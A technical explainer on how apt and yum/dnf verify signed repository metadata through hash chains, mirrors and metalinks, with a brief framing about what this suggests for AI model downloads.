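# Signed repository metadata in Linux package managers, and what it suggests for AI model downloads

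## Packages, mirrors and what a signed index protects

Signed repository metadata lets a Linux computer check automatically, on every update, that the software it downloads is what the distribution published. A distribution is a complete operating system, such as Debian, Ubuntu or Fedora, that volunteers or a company assemble from thousands of programs written by other people (called "upstream"). The distribution builds their source code into packages and publishes them. Users download these with a package manager, which is apt on Debian and Ubuntu, and yum or its successor dnf on Fedora and Red Hat's systems. The distribution signs one small file, and a chain of hashes extends that signature to everything else in the collection.

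### Packages and repositories

A package is an archive that holds a program's files and a description of them. The description of hello, a tiny program that Debian uses as a teaching example, gives its name, version, processor type and dependency on version 2.14 or later of the C library, libc6. A Debian package can also contain scripts that run automatically before or after the package manager unpacks the files. *A Look In the Mirror* (Cappos, Samuel and colleagues, 2008), a study of ten package managers, notes that installation runs with the rights of the superuser, the account that may do anything. Someone who controls a package therefore controls any computer that installs it.

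A package repository is a server from which package managers download packages. It also holds the repository metadata, which are files that list the packages and their versions, dependencies and hashes. The package manager downloads these lists first to find out which packages exist and which dependencies a requested package needs. A small top-level file contains the hashes of the lists. This file is called Release or InRelease in apt repositories and repomd.xml in rpm repositories.

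Debian 13 contains 69,830 packages (Debian, 2025). The whole Debian archive, which spans several releases and many processor types, took up 5,569 GB in June 2026, according to Debian's *Mirror Size* page.

### Why outsiders serve the files

A mirror is a server that offers users a copy of a repository. Mirrors spread the load and speed up downloads. Volunteer organizations typically run them (Ozga, Le Quoc and Fetzer, 2021, *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system*), and the distribution has only limited control over what they do. Cappos and colleagues found in 2008 that all but two of the popular distributions depended on such mirrors, and attributed this to cost and management overhead. A very small distribution can manage with a few servers of its own, and one with paying customers can spend their fees on internal mirrors.

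Debian has hundreds of mirrors. To add one, an operator copies the archive, synchronizes it four times a day and registers with Debian through a web form. Launchpad's *Official Archive Mirrors for Ubuntu* lists both universities, such as Tsinghua and Simon Fraser, and commercial hosting companies. Mirrors often copy from other mirrors. *Debian Mirrors Hierarchy* (2024) describes updates that reach its author in India after passing through two servers in the United States, one in Taiwan and one in India. It also notes that Debian's general-purpose download address runs on the network of Fastly, a commercial sponsor. Debian makes an exception for security updates, which it asks users to fetch from its own service.

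An encrypted HTTPS connection lets a computer confirm which server it has reached and keeps others on the network from altering the traffic. However, it does not protect against a server operator who alters the files.

AI model distributors face the same problem. *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (Kalu and Davis, 2025) lists mirrors of Hugging Face, a central site for model downloads, alongside those of Debian and Ubuntu, and argues that a site's access controls no longer protect a file once someone else serves a copy of it. Linux distributions have used automatic checks to address this problem for about two decades, and model distributors can learn as much from their mistakes as from their successes.

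### One signature over three files

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, which package managers commonly use, produces 64 hexadecimal digits whether the file is a one-line note or a web browser. *Cryptographic hash function*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, requires that it be infeasible to construct a file that has a given hash or to find two files that share one, so the hash works as a fingerprint. A hash alone is not evidence of where a file came from, because an attacker who swaps the file can also swap the hash published next to it.

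A public-key signature relies on two matching keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and gives out the public one. Only the private key can produce a valid signature on a file, and anyone with the public key can check it. A signature shows who signed the file and that it hasn't changed since, but, as NIST notes in its *digital signature* entry, it does not keep the file's contents secret. This hardly matters for software that anyone may download.

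OpenPGP is the format for keys and signatures that apt, rpm and most upstream authors use; GnuPG and Sequoia are two programs that implement it. Under the current standard, *RFC 9580* by Wouters, Huigens and colleagues, the sender's software hashes the message and uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash. The receiver's software hashes its own copy and checks the result against the signature. The standard does not cover how keys are stored and managed, so each distribution has had to find its own way of getting the right public key onto its users' machines. The archive key is the key a distribution uses to sign its top-level file.

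A toy repository of three files is enough to show how the pieces fit. The hashes here are invented and cut to four digits.

```
top.txt      list.txt has hash 7c1e
             [signature on the line above, by the archive key]

list.txt     package hello, version 2.9, needs libc6
             hello.deb has hash a41f

hello.deb    [the program itself]
```

The user's computer already has the public half of the archive key. It downloads top.txt and uses the key to check the signature. If the signature is valid, the computer can rely on the hash that top.txt lists for list.txt, which is 7c1e. It then downloads list.txt and hashes it. If the result is 7c1e, the computer can also rely on the contents of list.txt, including the hash of hello.deb, which is a41f. It downloads hello.deb, hashes it, and installs it only if the result is a41f.

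If a mirror's operator hides a back door in hello.deb, the file's hash changes, say to 90d2, and the package manager rejects it. The operator can change list.txt to read 90d2, but then list.txt no longer has the hash 7c1e recorded in top.txt. Changing top.txt to match the new list breaks the signature, and making a new signature requires the private key, which the operator does not have. Changing the dependency line so that hello appears to need an extra package fails in the same way.

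The same method works for any number of packages. With 69,830 of them, the lists are longer, and a real top-level file covers many lists, but the distribution still signs only once. When a package changes, the distribution recomputes a few hashes and signs the small file again. This takes little enough work that Debian can update its main archive four times a day. The packages themselves don't need signatures, and Debian's usually have none, according to the Debian Handbook's *Checking Package Authenticity*.

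### The attacker in the threat model

Cappos and colleagues describe an attacker who can answer a package manager's requests with any files, whether by sitting on the network between the user and the server, tricking the computer into contacting the wrong server, or running an official mirror. The attacker does not have a trusted signing key, but can easily get old packages and metadata with signatures that were correct when issued, and knows how to exploit flaws in some of those old versions. They do not assume that the attacker knows of flaws in current versions. The APT manual similarly names network interference and the compromise of a mirror as the two attacks that apt's checks should prevent.

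To test whether an attacker could get a mirror accepted, Cappos and colleagues invented a hosting company and an administrator, leased a server for $200 a month, and offered public mirrors to Ubuntu, Debian, Fedora, CentOS and openSUSE. All five distributions added the mirrors to their official lists, and military and government computers were among those that downloaded from them. Distributions may vet applicants more closely now, but it would be unsafe to rely on that. Ozga and colleagues, writing in 2021, still designed their system assuming that an attacker controls some of the official mirrors.

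### Three places for a signature

A distribution can sign each package, each package's metadata, or the top-level file. The choice considerably affects how well users are protected against the attacker just described.

Package signatures stop forged packages, but they don't protect the package lists, and they let a mirror offer any combination of old package versions that the distribution has signed. In 2008, yum and urpmi, the package manager of Mandriva Linux, relied on package signatures alone. Neither compared the lists with the packages that arrived, so a mirror could add a false dependency to a list and get a genuine but vulnerable package installed alongside whatever the user had asked for.

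Signing each package's metadata rules out false dependencies. Any further protection depends on how the metadata is organized. Portage, the package manager of Gentoo Linux, kept a separate signed file for every version of every package, so a mirror could still choose an old version of any individual package. Stork, a research package manager, prevented this by putting the hashes for all packages into one signed file.

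Apt and openSUSE's YaST use a signed top-level file, so a mirror has to present the repository exactly as it stood at a single moment. That moment can be in the past because an old top-level file still has a valid signature. Replay attacks (serving outdated metadata) and freeze attacks (serving the same metadata forever) therefore need a separate defence based on dates.

To put rough numbers on the ranking, Cappos and colleagues logged 13 days of requests to their CentOS mirror and estimated how many clients a malicious operator could have compromised using 25 vulnerable package versions. The estimate was around 900 clients if the mirror could mix old versions freely, about a quarter of the number with weaker protection or none. It fell below 500 if the mirror had to stick to one snapshot, and to zero if the package manager also refused outdated metadata. The 900 and 500 figures are upper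 bounds, and the vulnerable versions were chosen at random, so the ranking is more reliable than the counts.

The top-level signature is little use for a package that arrives by itself, from a website or a colleague, because the computer has no signed list to compare it with. A signature inside the package works wherever the package came from. Cappos and colleagues therefore recommended combining a top-level signature with one of the other two, and measured an overhead of only 2 to 5% when they combined two layers in Stork.

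### What lies outside the model

The scheme depends on the security of the distribution's own machines and keys. The APT manual states that it does not protect against an attacker who takes over the master server that signs the packages or obtains the key that signs the top-level file.

Something close to this happened in August 2008, when Red Hat's *RHSA-2008:0855* (2008) disclosed that an intruder had signed a small number of packages of OpenSSH, the standard program for remote login. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2008-3844* entry, the packages had been maliciously modified and signed with a genuine Red Hat key, so a computer that checked only the package signature would have accepted them. Red Hat was highly confident that its own update service had not delivered any, and it addressed the warning mainly to people who got their packages elsewhere. The portability of package signatures is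 a liability in such a case, because a malicious package with a valid signature passes the check wherever it was downloaded from. If clients had also required a signed top-level file, the intruder would have needed to get the packages into a signed list as well.

Harmful code can also enter without any break-in at the distribution. In March 2024 Andres Freund discovered that the source tarballs (the archives of source code that upstream publishes) of xz-utils, a widely used compression tool, inserted malicious code into a library during the build. CNCF's *Malicious maintainer introduces sophisticated backdoor in xz* describes how someone had worked for several years to become a maintainer of the project. Distributions including Fedora, openSUSE and Arch Linux shipped the compromised code. Bonaccorso (2024) reported in *Debian Security Advisory 5649-1* that the compromised packages had reached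 Debian's testing, unstable and experimental branches, though no stable release was known to be affected. Because Debian had packaged the code itself, in good faith, an unaltered copy from a mirror would pass a package manager's hash and signature checks.

According to the APT manual, trusting an archive means trusting the people who maintain it, which is different from knowing that every package is harmless. Few distributions check directly for harmful packages. For *A Study of Malware Prevention in Linux Distributions*, Vu, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) interviewed maintainers at several major distributions and found that only one, Wolfi OS, actively scanned its packages for malware. Most of the effort had gone into reproducible builds, which let anyone rebuild a package from source and get an identical file. Reproducible builds expose tampering during the build, but they don't catch malicious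 code that was already in the source.

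## Signing and verifying an apt repository

An apt repository contains a signed top-level file called InRelease, lists of packages in files named Packages, and the packages, whose names end in .deb. Debian produces the packages first, then the lists, then InRelease, and apt checks them in the reverse order.

### From the upload to the signed file

A maintainer uploads a new version of a package to Debian's archive server with a "changes" file, which lists the package's name, version and intended branch, and the hashes of the uploaded files. The maintainer signs this file with a personal OpenPGP key. Because the file contains the hashes, that one signature covers every file in the upload.

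Debian (2025) published a typical example, the changes file for version 2025.1 of debian-archive-keyring, the package that delivers Debian's public archive keys. The file is dated April 9, 2025, lists Jonathan Wiltshire as the person who made the changes, and gives "unstable" as the branch. Its Architecture field is "source", so the upload contained no finished package. Debian's build machines turn such source code into .deb files and upload them with their own signatures.

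The archive accepts an upload only if the signing key is in one of Debian's maintainer keyrings. According to the APT manual, maintainers sign one another's keys under set procedures that confirm who holds each key. After accepting an upload, the archive removes the maintainer's signature. It then writes the package's hashes into Packages, writes the hashes of all the Packages files into Release, and signs Release with the archive key.

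Because the archive removes the maintainer's signature, a user's computer needs only a few archive keys. Otherwise it would have to track the keys of about a thousand people, who join, leave and sometimes lose their keys. But users must rely on the archive server to have checked the upload properly, because they can't repeat that check with the files apt downloads.

### InRelease and Packages in Debian 13

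Debian's current stable release is Debian 13, code-named trixie. Debian collects fixes for it in point releases, the newest of which in November 2026 was 13.8 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Debian 13.8 bundles kernel and Chromium security fixes*). Each point release comes with a new InRelease file, which is small even though its signature covers a release of 69,830 packages. The file for the May 2026 point release was 137 KB, according to the University of Strasbourg's *Index of /linux/distributions/debian/zzz-dists/trixie*, a directory listing on a Debian mirror.

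The excerpt below uses values from Debian 13.1, released in September 2025. It leaves out some fields and most of the hash lines, and shows only the first twelve digits of each hash.

```
Origin: Debian
Label: Debian
Suite: stable
Version: 13.1
Codename: trixie
Acquire-By-Hash: yes
Components: main contrib non-free-firmware non-free
SHA256:
 46abc04edbe9...   4530636  main/binary-all/Packages.xz
 fdaeb40284a1...   6096614  main/binary-all/Packages.gz
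 050a55979081...   9668632  main/binary-amd64/Packages.xz
 04b1ce867ba4...  13319995  main/binary-amd64/Packages.gz
```

Origin identifies the publisher, and Label identifies the set of packages. Suite gives the release's current role, so it changes when a newer release becomes stable, while Codename stays the same. Users can write rules that refer to these fields, for example to prefer one publisher's packages over another's. *Debian Release file fields* advises repository operators to give Origin and Label useful values, and notes that Debian labels its separate security repository Debian-Security.

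Each line under SHA256 gives a hash, a size in bytes and a path. The file has many lines because Debian publishes separate lists for each processor type and component, and compresses them in more than one way. The amd64 lists are for ordinary PCs. A PC that uses the main component downloads Packages.xz, which is 9.7 MB according to CWI's *Index of /debian/dists/trixie/main/binary-amd64/*, a file listing from a mirror at a Dutch research institute.

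Packages contains one entry per package. This is part of an entry from the security repository, as copied by a mirror at Batangas State University in the Philippines. The package belongs to AIDE, a program that detects altered files. The excerpt shortens the path and the hash:

```
Package: aide-dynamic
Filename: pool/.../aide-dynamic_0.19.1-2+deb13u1_all.deb
Size: 35280
SHA256: 57e5dd21068c...
```

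The security repository has its own InRelease file, so the hash covering this entry's list is in that file, not in the excerpt above.

### What apt checks, in order

The command `apt update` refreshes the lists, and `apt install` fetches and installs a package. Together they make these checks:

1. `apt update` asks the mirror for InRelease. If the mirror answers that the file has not changed since the last update, apt prints "Hit" and uses the copy it already has. Otherwise it prints "Get" and downloads the new one.
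2. A separate program checks the signature. On Debian 13 this is usually sqv, which is part of the Sequoia project; older releases use GnuPG's gpgv. The key has to be one that the computer's settings accept for that repository.
3. Apt checks the file's expiry date, if it has one, and compares fields such as Origin and Codename with those of the previous InRelease. Since version 1.5, from 2017, the user has to confirm a change before apt takes further updates from the repository. The reason is that a new codename may mean a whole new version of the operating system.
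4. Apt picks out the lists it needs, skips those it already has in the current version, and downloads the rest into a directory called "partial". It hashes each one and moves it to `/var/lib/apt/lists` only if the hash matches the one in InRelease.
5. `apt install` looks the package up in the stored lists, works out which other packages it needs, and downloads the .deb files.
6. Apt compares each file's size and SHA-256 hash with its entry in Packages. If they match, it passes the file to dpkg, the program that unpacks and installs it.

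`apt install` does not need to check a signature because it uses lists that `apt update` has already verified. Until Debian fixed a flaw in November 2026, a retried download could let an attacker replace a package that apt had already checked, according to The Hacker News' *Debian and Ubuntu APT Flaw Lets MitM Attackers Swap Verified Packages* (2026).

Debian's installer makes the same checks before apt is installed. According to the Debian Wiki's *All about secure apt*, the installer uses the signed Release file to set up the base system and to verify the parts of itself that it downloads.

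The wiki also gives commands for following the chain by hand. Updated for Debian 13, and for a computer that downloads from deb.debian.org, they look like this:

```
cd /var/lib/apt/lists
gpgv --keyring /usr/share/keyrings/debian-archive-keyring.gpg \
     deb.debian.org_debian_dists_trixie_InRelease
grep ' main/binary-amd64/Packages$' deb.debian.org_debian_dists_trixie_InRelease
sha256sum deb.debian.org_debian_dists_trixie_main_binary-amd64_Packages

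cd /tmp
apt download hello
apt-cache show hello | grep SHA256
sha256sum hello_*.deb
```

The first command checks the signature. The 64-digit hash that `grep` finds in InRelease should match the output of the first `sha256sum`, and the last two commands should give identical hashes.

### What happens when one byte changes

Suppose a mirror's operator changes one byte of the aide-dynamic package. The file is still 35,280 bytes long, but its SHA-256 hash is different. `apt install` stops with the error "Hash Sum mismatch", prints the expected and actual hashes, and installs nothing. If the operator adds a byte instead, apt may report an unexpected file size before it checks the hash.

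A changed byte in Packages causes the same error one step earlier, during `apt update`. Apt's automated test for this case, Debian's *test-hashsum-verification*, starts with no stored lists and gives apt a Packages file that does not match the signed Release file. The update must fail with "Hash Sum mismatch" and leave no Packages file behind, and a later search for a package must fail with "Unable to locate package". A computer with lists from an earlier update keeps using them.

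If the changed byte is in the signed text of InRelease, the signature no longer matches. On Debian 13, apt then prints "Sub-process /usr/bin/sqv returned an error code (1)", followed by sqv's reason. Output posted to a Debian mailing list (Debian, 2025) has this form, although the error there was caused by an outdated hash function in the signing key. If the computer has older lists, apt adds, "The repository is not updated and the previous index files will be used."

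Apt rejects new metadata that fails verification, and the computer keeps using the old metadata. This seems a sensible compromise for a machine that someone watches. On an unattended server, the only sign of trouble may be a warning in an unread log while the installed software becomes outdated.

The errors look the same whether the cause is an attack, a damaged download or a badly timed one. Cohen (2017), in *Hash Sum mismatch when running apt-get update*, reported the message to Debian as a bug in apt. False alarms harm security somewhat, because users who often see them have good reason to stop taking them seriously. Two changes to the repository format have removed most of the false alarms caused by badly timed downloads.

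### InRelease, Release.gpg and by-hash paths

Debian publishes the signed top-level file in two forms. The first is a plain text file, Release, with its signature in a separate file, Release.gpg. The second is InRelease, which contains both the text and the signature. The Debian Handbook describes InRelease as the signed file since Debian 10 and Release as a legacy file.

Because Release and its signature, Release.gpg, are separate files, apt has to download them one after the other. If the server replaces both between the two downloads, apt gets the old text and the new signature, and the check fails even though nobody has tampered with anything. In the Strasbourg listing of May 2026, Release is timestamped 11:42 and Release.gpg 11:51, so signing is a separate step that can come several minutes after the text is written.

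Launchpad's *apt won't redownload Release.gpg after inconsistent cache updates* describes how this affected the Ubuntu Cloud Archive, a repository of server software that changed every hour. Its servers began serving new files at about ten minutes to the hour, first Packages and then the Release files, and a client that connected during the changeover could get a mixture of old and new files. Apt then did not download the signature again on later attempts, so the error persisted after the changeover and broke automated installations. InRelease avoids this problem because one request fetches both the Release text and its signature. However, apt has to separate the signed text from anything else in the file, and mistakes in that code can be dangerous.

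The same thing can happen between InRelease and Packages. A client may download InRelease just before an update and Packages.xz just after it, and the hashes then don't match. Launchpad's *apt repository disk format has race conditions* proposed to give every version of every list a unique name, so that an old InRelease would still lead to the old lists. Debian's by-hash directories do this by using the hash as the file name. For the first line of the excerpt above, the path is:

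```
main/binary-all/by-hash/SHA256/
  46abc04edbe96ef80974acff9be31279c148081144073d18f62de017adcda8c6
```

The line "Acquire-By-Hash: yes" in InRelease indicates that these paths exist. A publisher keeps old versions in the directory for a while after an update, so a client that started with the old InRelease can still download the files it lists. Apt still checks each file's hash after downloading it, so it rejects a different file that a mirror has put under the right name.

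The by-hash files are additional copies. On the CWI mirror, the by-hash directory for amd64 holds files of 13,319,995 and 9,668,632 bytes, the same sizes as Packages.gz and Packages.xz. The Launchpad proposal also kept the old names while old versions of apt were in use. Rpm repositories have faced a similar problem. In a Fedora ticket about signing repomd.xml, a commenter objected that a separate signature file would add another race condition, and pointed to Debian's move to inline signatures.

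### Signing a repository of one's own

Anyone can publish an apt repository. For a directory of .deb files on a web server, these commands are enough:

```
cd /srv/repo
apt-ftparchive packages . > Packages
xz --keep --force Packages
apt-ftparchive release . > Release
gpg --clearsign -o InRelease Release
gpg -abs -o Release.gpg Release
```

The first `apt-ftparchive` command reads the packages and writes their descriptions and hashes into Packages, and the second writes the hashes of the lists into Release. The `--clearsign` option puts the signature in the same file as the text. The `-abs` options produce a separate signature file for clients that don't read InRelease. The publisher has to repeat the sequence whenever a package changes.

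Users also need the public key. The APT manual asks publishers to announce its fingerprint, a short hash that identifies the key, and to explain how to add the key to apt. If users can't get the key securely, the rest of the chain is useless to them. Apt also rejects some types of key. According to Linuxiac's *APT 3.3.9 Package Manager Updates Cryptographic Policies* (2026), version 3.3.9, which reached Debian's unstable branch in December 2026, no longer accepts keys that use the NIST P-256 elliptic curve when apt uses GnuPG, and will stop accepting them with Sequoia in March 2027.

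### How apt came to refuse unsigned repositories

Early versions of apt compared hashes but didn't check signatures. The Release file contained MD5 hashes of the package lists (the Packages files), which in turn contained MD5 hashes of the packages. Apt stopped if a hash didn't match, which caught damaged downloads. But a mirror's operator could alter a package and update the hashes in both files to match.

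Conectiva, a Brazilian distribution with its own variant of apt, was the first to fill this gap. Colin Walters and Isaac Jones wrote a version for Debian in 2003, and it became part of apt 0.6 around Christmas of that year. The Debian Wiki credits Matt Zimmerman with adding it to apt, but puts a question mark after his name. Debian began moving to apt 0.6 in February 2005, and users of the stable release got it with Debian 4.0 in April 2007.

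For years, apt only warned users when a check failed. According to an early edition of the APT manual, apt-get, the older form of the apt command, would for the time being only warn about unsigned archives. Someone installing a package from such an archive saw a list of packages that apt could not authenticate and the question "Install these packages without verification [y/N]?", and could continue by pressing "y". Until 2011, apt also ignored the hashes in a Release file that had no signature, so an unsigned repository lost their protection against damaged downloads.

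Apt 1.1, released in November 2015, made it harder to use a repository without recent signatures. *apt-secure (8)*, a manual page from the transition, describes a version of apt that still warned about such repositories but would later refuse them by default. Cautious users could turn on the refusal early. By Debian 10, released in July 2019, apt refused these repositories by default, as that release's manual page, Debian's *apt secure.8*, shows.

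Apt took up to fifteen years to go from first checking signatures to requiring them. A sudden change would have cut users off from every third-party repository that had not yet started signing. The long period of warnings gave publishers time to start, but until it ended, the protection depended on how a user answered a yes-or-no question.

### Overrides, and the rule against losing a signature

An administrator can still tell apt to accept an unsigned repository. The settings work either for all repositories or for a single one:

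| Setting for all repositories | Setting for one repository | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Acquire::AllowInsecureRepositories | allow-insecure=yes | Apt warns about a missing signature and carries on |
| Acquire::AllowWeakRepositories | allow-weak=yes | Apt accepts a repository that offers only outdated hashes, such as MD5 |
| Acquire::AllowDowngradeToInsecureRepositories | allow-downgrade-to-insecure=yes | Apt accepts a repository that used to have a valid signature and no longer does |
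| (none) | trusted=yes | Apt treats the packages as authenticated and gives no warning |

All three settings in the left-hand column are off by default. A Debian bug report from November 2025, *apt not verify Packages file hash if InRelease cache hit*, includes a list of settings from a Debian testing system in which all three are 0. The manual strongly discourages unsigned repositories and says that apt's developers will eventually remove every option for using them. Even with AllowInsecureRepositories on, apt-get asks for confirmation before installing a package from an unsigned repository, unless the user adds `--allow-unauthenticated` to the command.

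Suppose a company has an unsigned repository on its internal network, and an administrator turns on AllowInsecureRepositories so that apt will use it. The setting also applies to Debian's own repository. If it allowed downgrades too, a malicious mirror could remove the signature from Debian's files and change them, and apt would only warn. Downgrades therefore have a separate setting. If a repository previously had a valid signature and the signature disappears, apt reports an error even when AllowInsecureRepositories is on, unless the administrator has also allowed downgrades.

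This rule depends on the computer's record of earlier signatures. A new virtual machine or container with the same setting has no record of Debian's signature to compare with. Using allow-insecure=yes for the one internal repository is therefore much safer than changing the general setting.

### What apt does not check

Apt ignores signatures inside packages. A separate program, debsig-verify, can check them, but Debian packages rarely have any. According to the Debian Wiki, a computer with debsig-verify installed may reject ordinary Debian packages with the message "Origin Signature check failed". The wiki's solution is to remove the program.

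Apt also makes an exception for installation discs. According to the Debian Wiki, Debian does not sign the Release files on its CDs, and apt can trust packages from CDs without a signature. The setting that allows this, APT::Authentication::TrustCDROM, was on in the configuration from November 2025. Someone who installs from a disc therefore has to verify the disc image before using it.

The bug report that contains this configuration is about a different gap. When the mirror responds that InRelease has not changed, apt treats the lists on disk as correct and does not hash them again. The reporter found that a wrong Packages file could then stay in place, and apt would try to download packages that no longer existed until someone cleared the stored lists by hand. The reporter asked for apt to recheck the lists at every update, with an option to turn this off on slow computers.

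Apt used to do this, and it was slow on very old hardware. One user complained to Debian (2014) that each update kept a processor of almost 200 MHz more than 90% busy for minutes, even when nothing had changed. The machines that built packages for the same type of processor were slower still, at 25 to 50 MHz. The user proposed that if Release was unchanged, apt should recheck only its signature, since the lists must have passed their own check when they arrived.

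This reasoning seems sound for mirrors. In another Debian (2014) thread, an apt developer confirmed that apt verifies data before moving it into place, so a mirror can't change a list afterwards. Anyone who can alter files in `/var/lib/apt/lists` normally has superuser rights already and doesn't need to get around apt's checks. The remaining risk is that a failing disk or a bug in apt leaves a stale or broken list, which is more likely to make an update fail than to let a forged package through.

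## Signing and verifying an rpm repository for yum and dnf

By default on Fedora, Red Hat Enterprise Linux (RHEL) and Amazon Linux, yum and dnf check a signature inside each package but none on the top-level metadata file, repomd.xml. Apt, by contrast, checks one signature that covers the whole repository. openSUSE uses the same package and metadata formats as Fedora, but its package manager, zypper, works much more like apt.

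### gpgcheck and repo_gpgcheck

Two settings control these checks, and a repository can have either one without the other. With `gpgcheck=1`, dnf checks the signature on every package it downloads from the repository. With `repo_gpgcheck=1`, dnf downloads repomd.xml.asc, which contains a signature on repomd.xml, and refuses to use the repository's metadata unless that signature is valid.

In zypper, the gpgcheck setting covers both packages and metadata. Gompa (2017), in *RFE: Support pkg_gpgcheck config option*, asked dnf's developers to adopt the same meaning, but they declined because dnf had to stay compatible with yum. The eventual compromise was a setting called gpgcheck_policy, now part of DNF5, the current generation of dnf. Under the "legacy" policy, `gpgcheck=1` covers only packages from repositories. "Full" adds the metadata signature, and "all" also adds packages that the user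 installs from a file. Gompa proposed in 2019 that "full" be the built-in default, but DNF5 uses "legacy".

The defaults at the end of 2026 are as follows:

| System | Package signatures | Signature on repomd.xml |
|---|---|---|
| Fedora | On | Off (Fedora publishes no signature) |
| RHEL | On | Off |
| openSUSE | On only for unsigned repositories | On |
| Amazon Linux 2023 | On | Off (signature available since April 2026) |
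| Amazon Linux 2027, preview | On | Off (signature available) |

The RHEL entry is an inference from the discussion of Gompa's request. In that discussion, a dnf developer wrote that gpgcheck covered only packages, and the 2019 plan was to ship RHEL with "legacy" so nothing would change for its users. In *How to properly configure repo_gpgcheck base repository?*, an administrator describes copying RHEL 7 repositories to a local server and signing their metadata there.

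openSUSE's zypper follows the rules in *ZYPP.CONF(5)*, the manual for its underlying library, libzypp. Like apt, zypper accepts any package whose hash matches the metadata if the metadata has a valid signature. If the repository is unsigned, the user has to confirm its use, and each package then needs a valid signature. The confirmation prompt defaults to no, and an unattended run declines the repository. According to SUSE's *CVE-2017-7435, CVE-2017-7436 and CVE-2017-9269*, libzypp stopped automatically accepting unsigned packages and repositories in 2017 in response to those three vulnerabilities.

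With its built-in setting, DNF5 does not check package signatures. The protection shown in the table comes from configuration files that each distribution adds. This mattered in 2024, when one of those files changed.

### From repomd.xml to the package

The metadata of an rpm repository is in a directory called repodata. Copr (2026), Fedora's build service for community packages, shows these files for a small Fedora 44 repository (with the hashes shortened here):

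```
1c2eb89139a0...-primary.xml.gz       6.5 kB
209f1ab2fc81...-filelists.xml.gz     8.3 kB
5272096ecfc9...-other.xml.gz         2.5 kB
repomd.xml                           1.6 kB
```

Primary.xml serves the same purpose as Debian's Packages file, listing each package with its version, dependencies and hash. The filelists file lists the files in each package, and the third holds change logs. Repomd.xml gives the hash of each of these metadata files. The hashes also appear in the file names, as in Debian's by-hash directories.

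Here is the chain in simplified form. The first hash is from the Copr listing, and the package entry is invented:

```
repomd.xml
  <data type="primary">
    <checksum type="sha256">1c2eb89139a0...</checksum>
    <location href="repodata/1c2eb89139a0...-primary.xml.gz"/>

primary.xml
  <package type="rpm">
    <name>hello</name>
    <checksum type="sha256">a41f...</checksum>
    <location href="hello-2.12-1.x86_64.rpm"/>
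```

So far the design is the same as apt's. Anyone with a trustworthy copy of repomd.xml can check everything below it. But neither the Copr directory nor Fedora's own repositories contain the signature file, repomd.xml.asc, so yum and dnf need another basis for trust.

### How Fedora protects an unsigned repomd.xml

Dnf reads the address and settings of each repository from a "repo file". Up to Fedora 44, these files were in `/etc/yum.repos.d`. Fedora 45 moved them to `/usr`, according to *Fedora 45* (2026), a Russian news item on the release. These are the main lines of Fedora's own file, rearranged and slightly shortened from a copy in the August 2026 forum thread *Dnf offline upgrade skips GPG checks*:

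```
[fedora]
metalink=https://mirrors.fedoraproject.org/metalink?repo=fedora-$releasever...
#baseurl=http://download.example/pub/fedora/linux/releases/...
gpgcheck=1
gpgkey=file:///etc/pki/rpm-gpg/RPM-GPG-KEY-fedora-$releasever-$basearch
repo_gpgcheck=0
skip_if_unavailable=False
```

The first setting is the important one. A metalink is a file that Fedora's own servers send over HTTPS. It lists mirrors and the hashes that dnf should expect for repomd.xml. The forum thread *Why does dnf give GPG signature verification errors for repos with repo_gpgcheck=1?* includes a metalink from March 2025. That metalink describes a repomd.xml of 5,959 bytes with a timestamp of October 24, 2024, and a SHA-256 hash that begins with cccd8f40de89.

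With the metalink, an installation proceeds in these steps:

1. Dnf requests the metalink from mirrors.fedoraproject.org. The HTTPS certificate confirms that the server is Fedora's.
2. Dnf picks a mirror from the list, downloads repomd.xml and hashes it. If the hash is not one that the metalink lists, dnf skips the mirror and tries another.
3. It downloads primary.xml and the other lists it needs, and compares them with the hashes in repomd.xml.
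4. It works out the dependencies, downloads the packages and compares them with the hashes in primary.xml.
5. It checks the signature inside each package with Fedora's public key, which is already on the computer at the path that `gpgkey` gives.

Weimer, a Red Hat developer, wrote on a Fedora mailing list that a chain of hashes runs from the metalink to each package, so any tampering would be detected. The signature in step 5 is therefore a second layer of protection for packages from Fedora's own repositories. It still stops a forged package if the HTTPS connection or the metalink server is compromised.

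According to Fedora Magazine's *How Fedora Secures Package Delivery*, Fedora regenerates its repositories every day and sends repomd.xml hashes from at most the last three days, so a mirror can be a day behind but not a week. After releasing an important security fix, Fedora's administrators can also press an "Emergency" button that makes the metalink servers reject every older repomd.xml immediately. Only Fedora's master servers then qualify until the other mirrors catch up.

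The timestamp in the March 2025 metalink was more than four months old when Fedora sent it. An old repomd.xml can still be current if the repository has not changed. Fedora's servers track which version is current, so dnf does not have to infer this from the file's age.

### Fedora's reasons, and the objections

Users have asked Fedora to sign repomd.xml for more than a decade. Joonas (2014), in *yum repo metadata is not verified*, pointed out that yum had supported signed metadata since 2008 and that without signatures an attacker on the network could keep updates from reaching a computer. Dennis Gilmore, who handled the request for Fedora, replied that the metalink already prevented this.

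Fedora's main reason for not signing is that a signature would not show whether the metadata is current. Fedora Magazine explains that the format has no field for an expiry date. OpenPGP signatures can have their own expiry dates, but librepo, the library that downloads metadata for dnf, treated expired signatures as valid. A mirror could therefore have served a signed repomd.xml from years earlier, pointing to packages with known flaws, and dnf would have accepted it. The metalink's short list of hashes limits how old the metadata can be, as an expiry date would.

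The other reason is that a separate signature file would cause the timing failures that Debian had with Release and Release.gpg. Fedora's updates were already prone to them because its repositories keep only one version of each package. This seems the weaker reason, since openSUSE's repositories work with a separate signature file. It helps that zypper always fetches repomd.xml, its signature and its key from openSUSE's central server, even when mirrors supply everything else.

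*Repository metadata signing?*, which Marczykowski-Górecki posted to a Fedora mailing list in 2020, raised several objections. An attacker could send a metalink with hashes they had chosen, either by breaking into Fedora's metalink server or by persuading a certificate authority to issue a false certificate for it and intercepting the connection. The attacker could then hide particular updates from particular users, or send metadata crafted to exploit a flaw in the program that reads it. Marczykowski-Górecki called the conditions for the certificate attack "rather extreme", which seems fair. One proposed remedy was to have dnf accept only a certificate that Fedora had specified in advance, so that dnf would not have to rely on certificate authorities and the metadata would not have to be signed.

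A more ordinary weakness arises with fixed mirrors. Many organizations keep a local copy of Fedora's repositories and point their computers straight at it. The administrator replaces the metalink line with a baseurl line, so the computers no longer get hashes from Fedora's servers. The sample baseurl in Fedora's own repo file even uses unencrypted HTTP. Petr Spacek raised this in 2015 in the discussion of Joonas's request, and said it happened often in internal networks. Third-party repositories without a metalink have the same problem.

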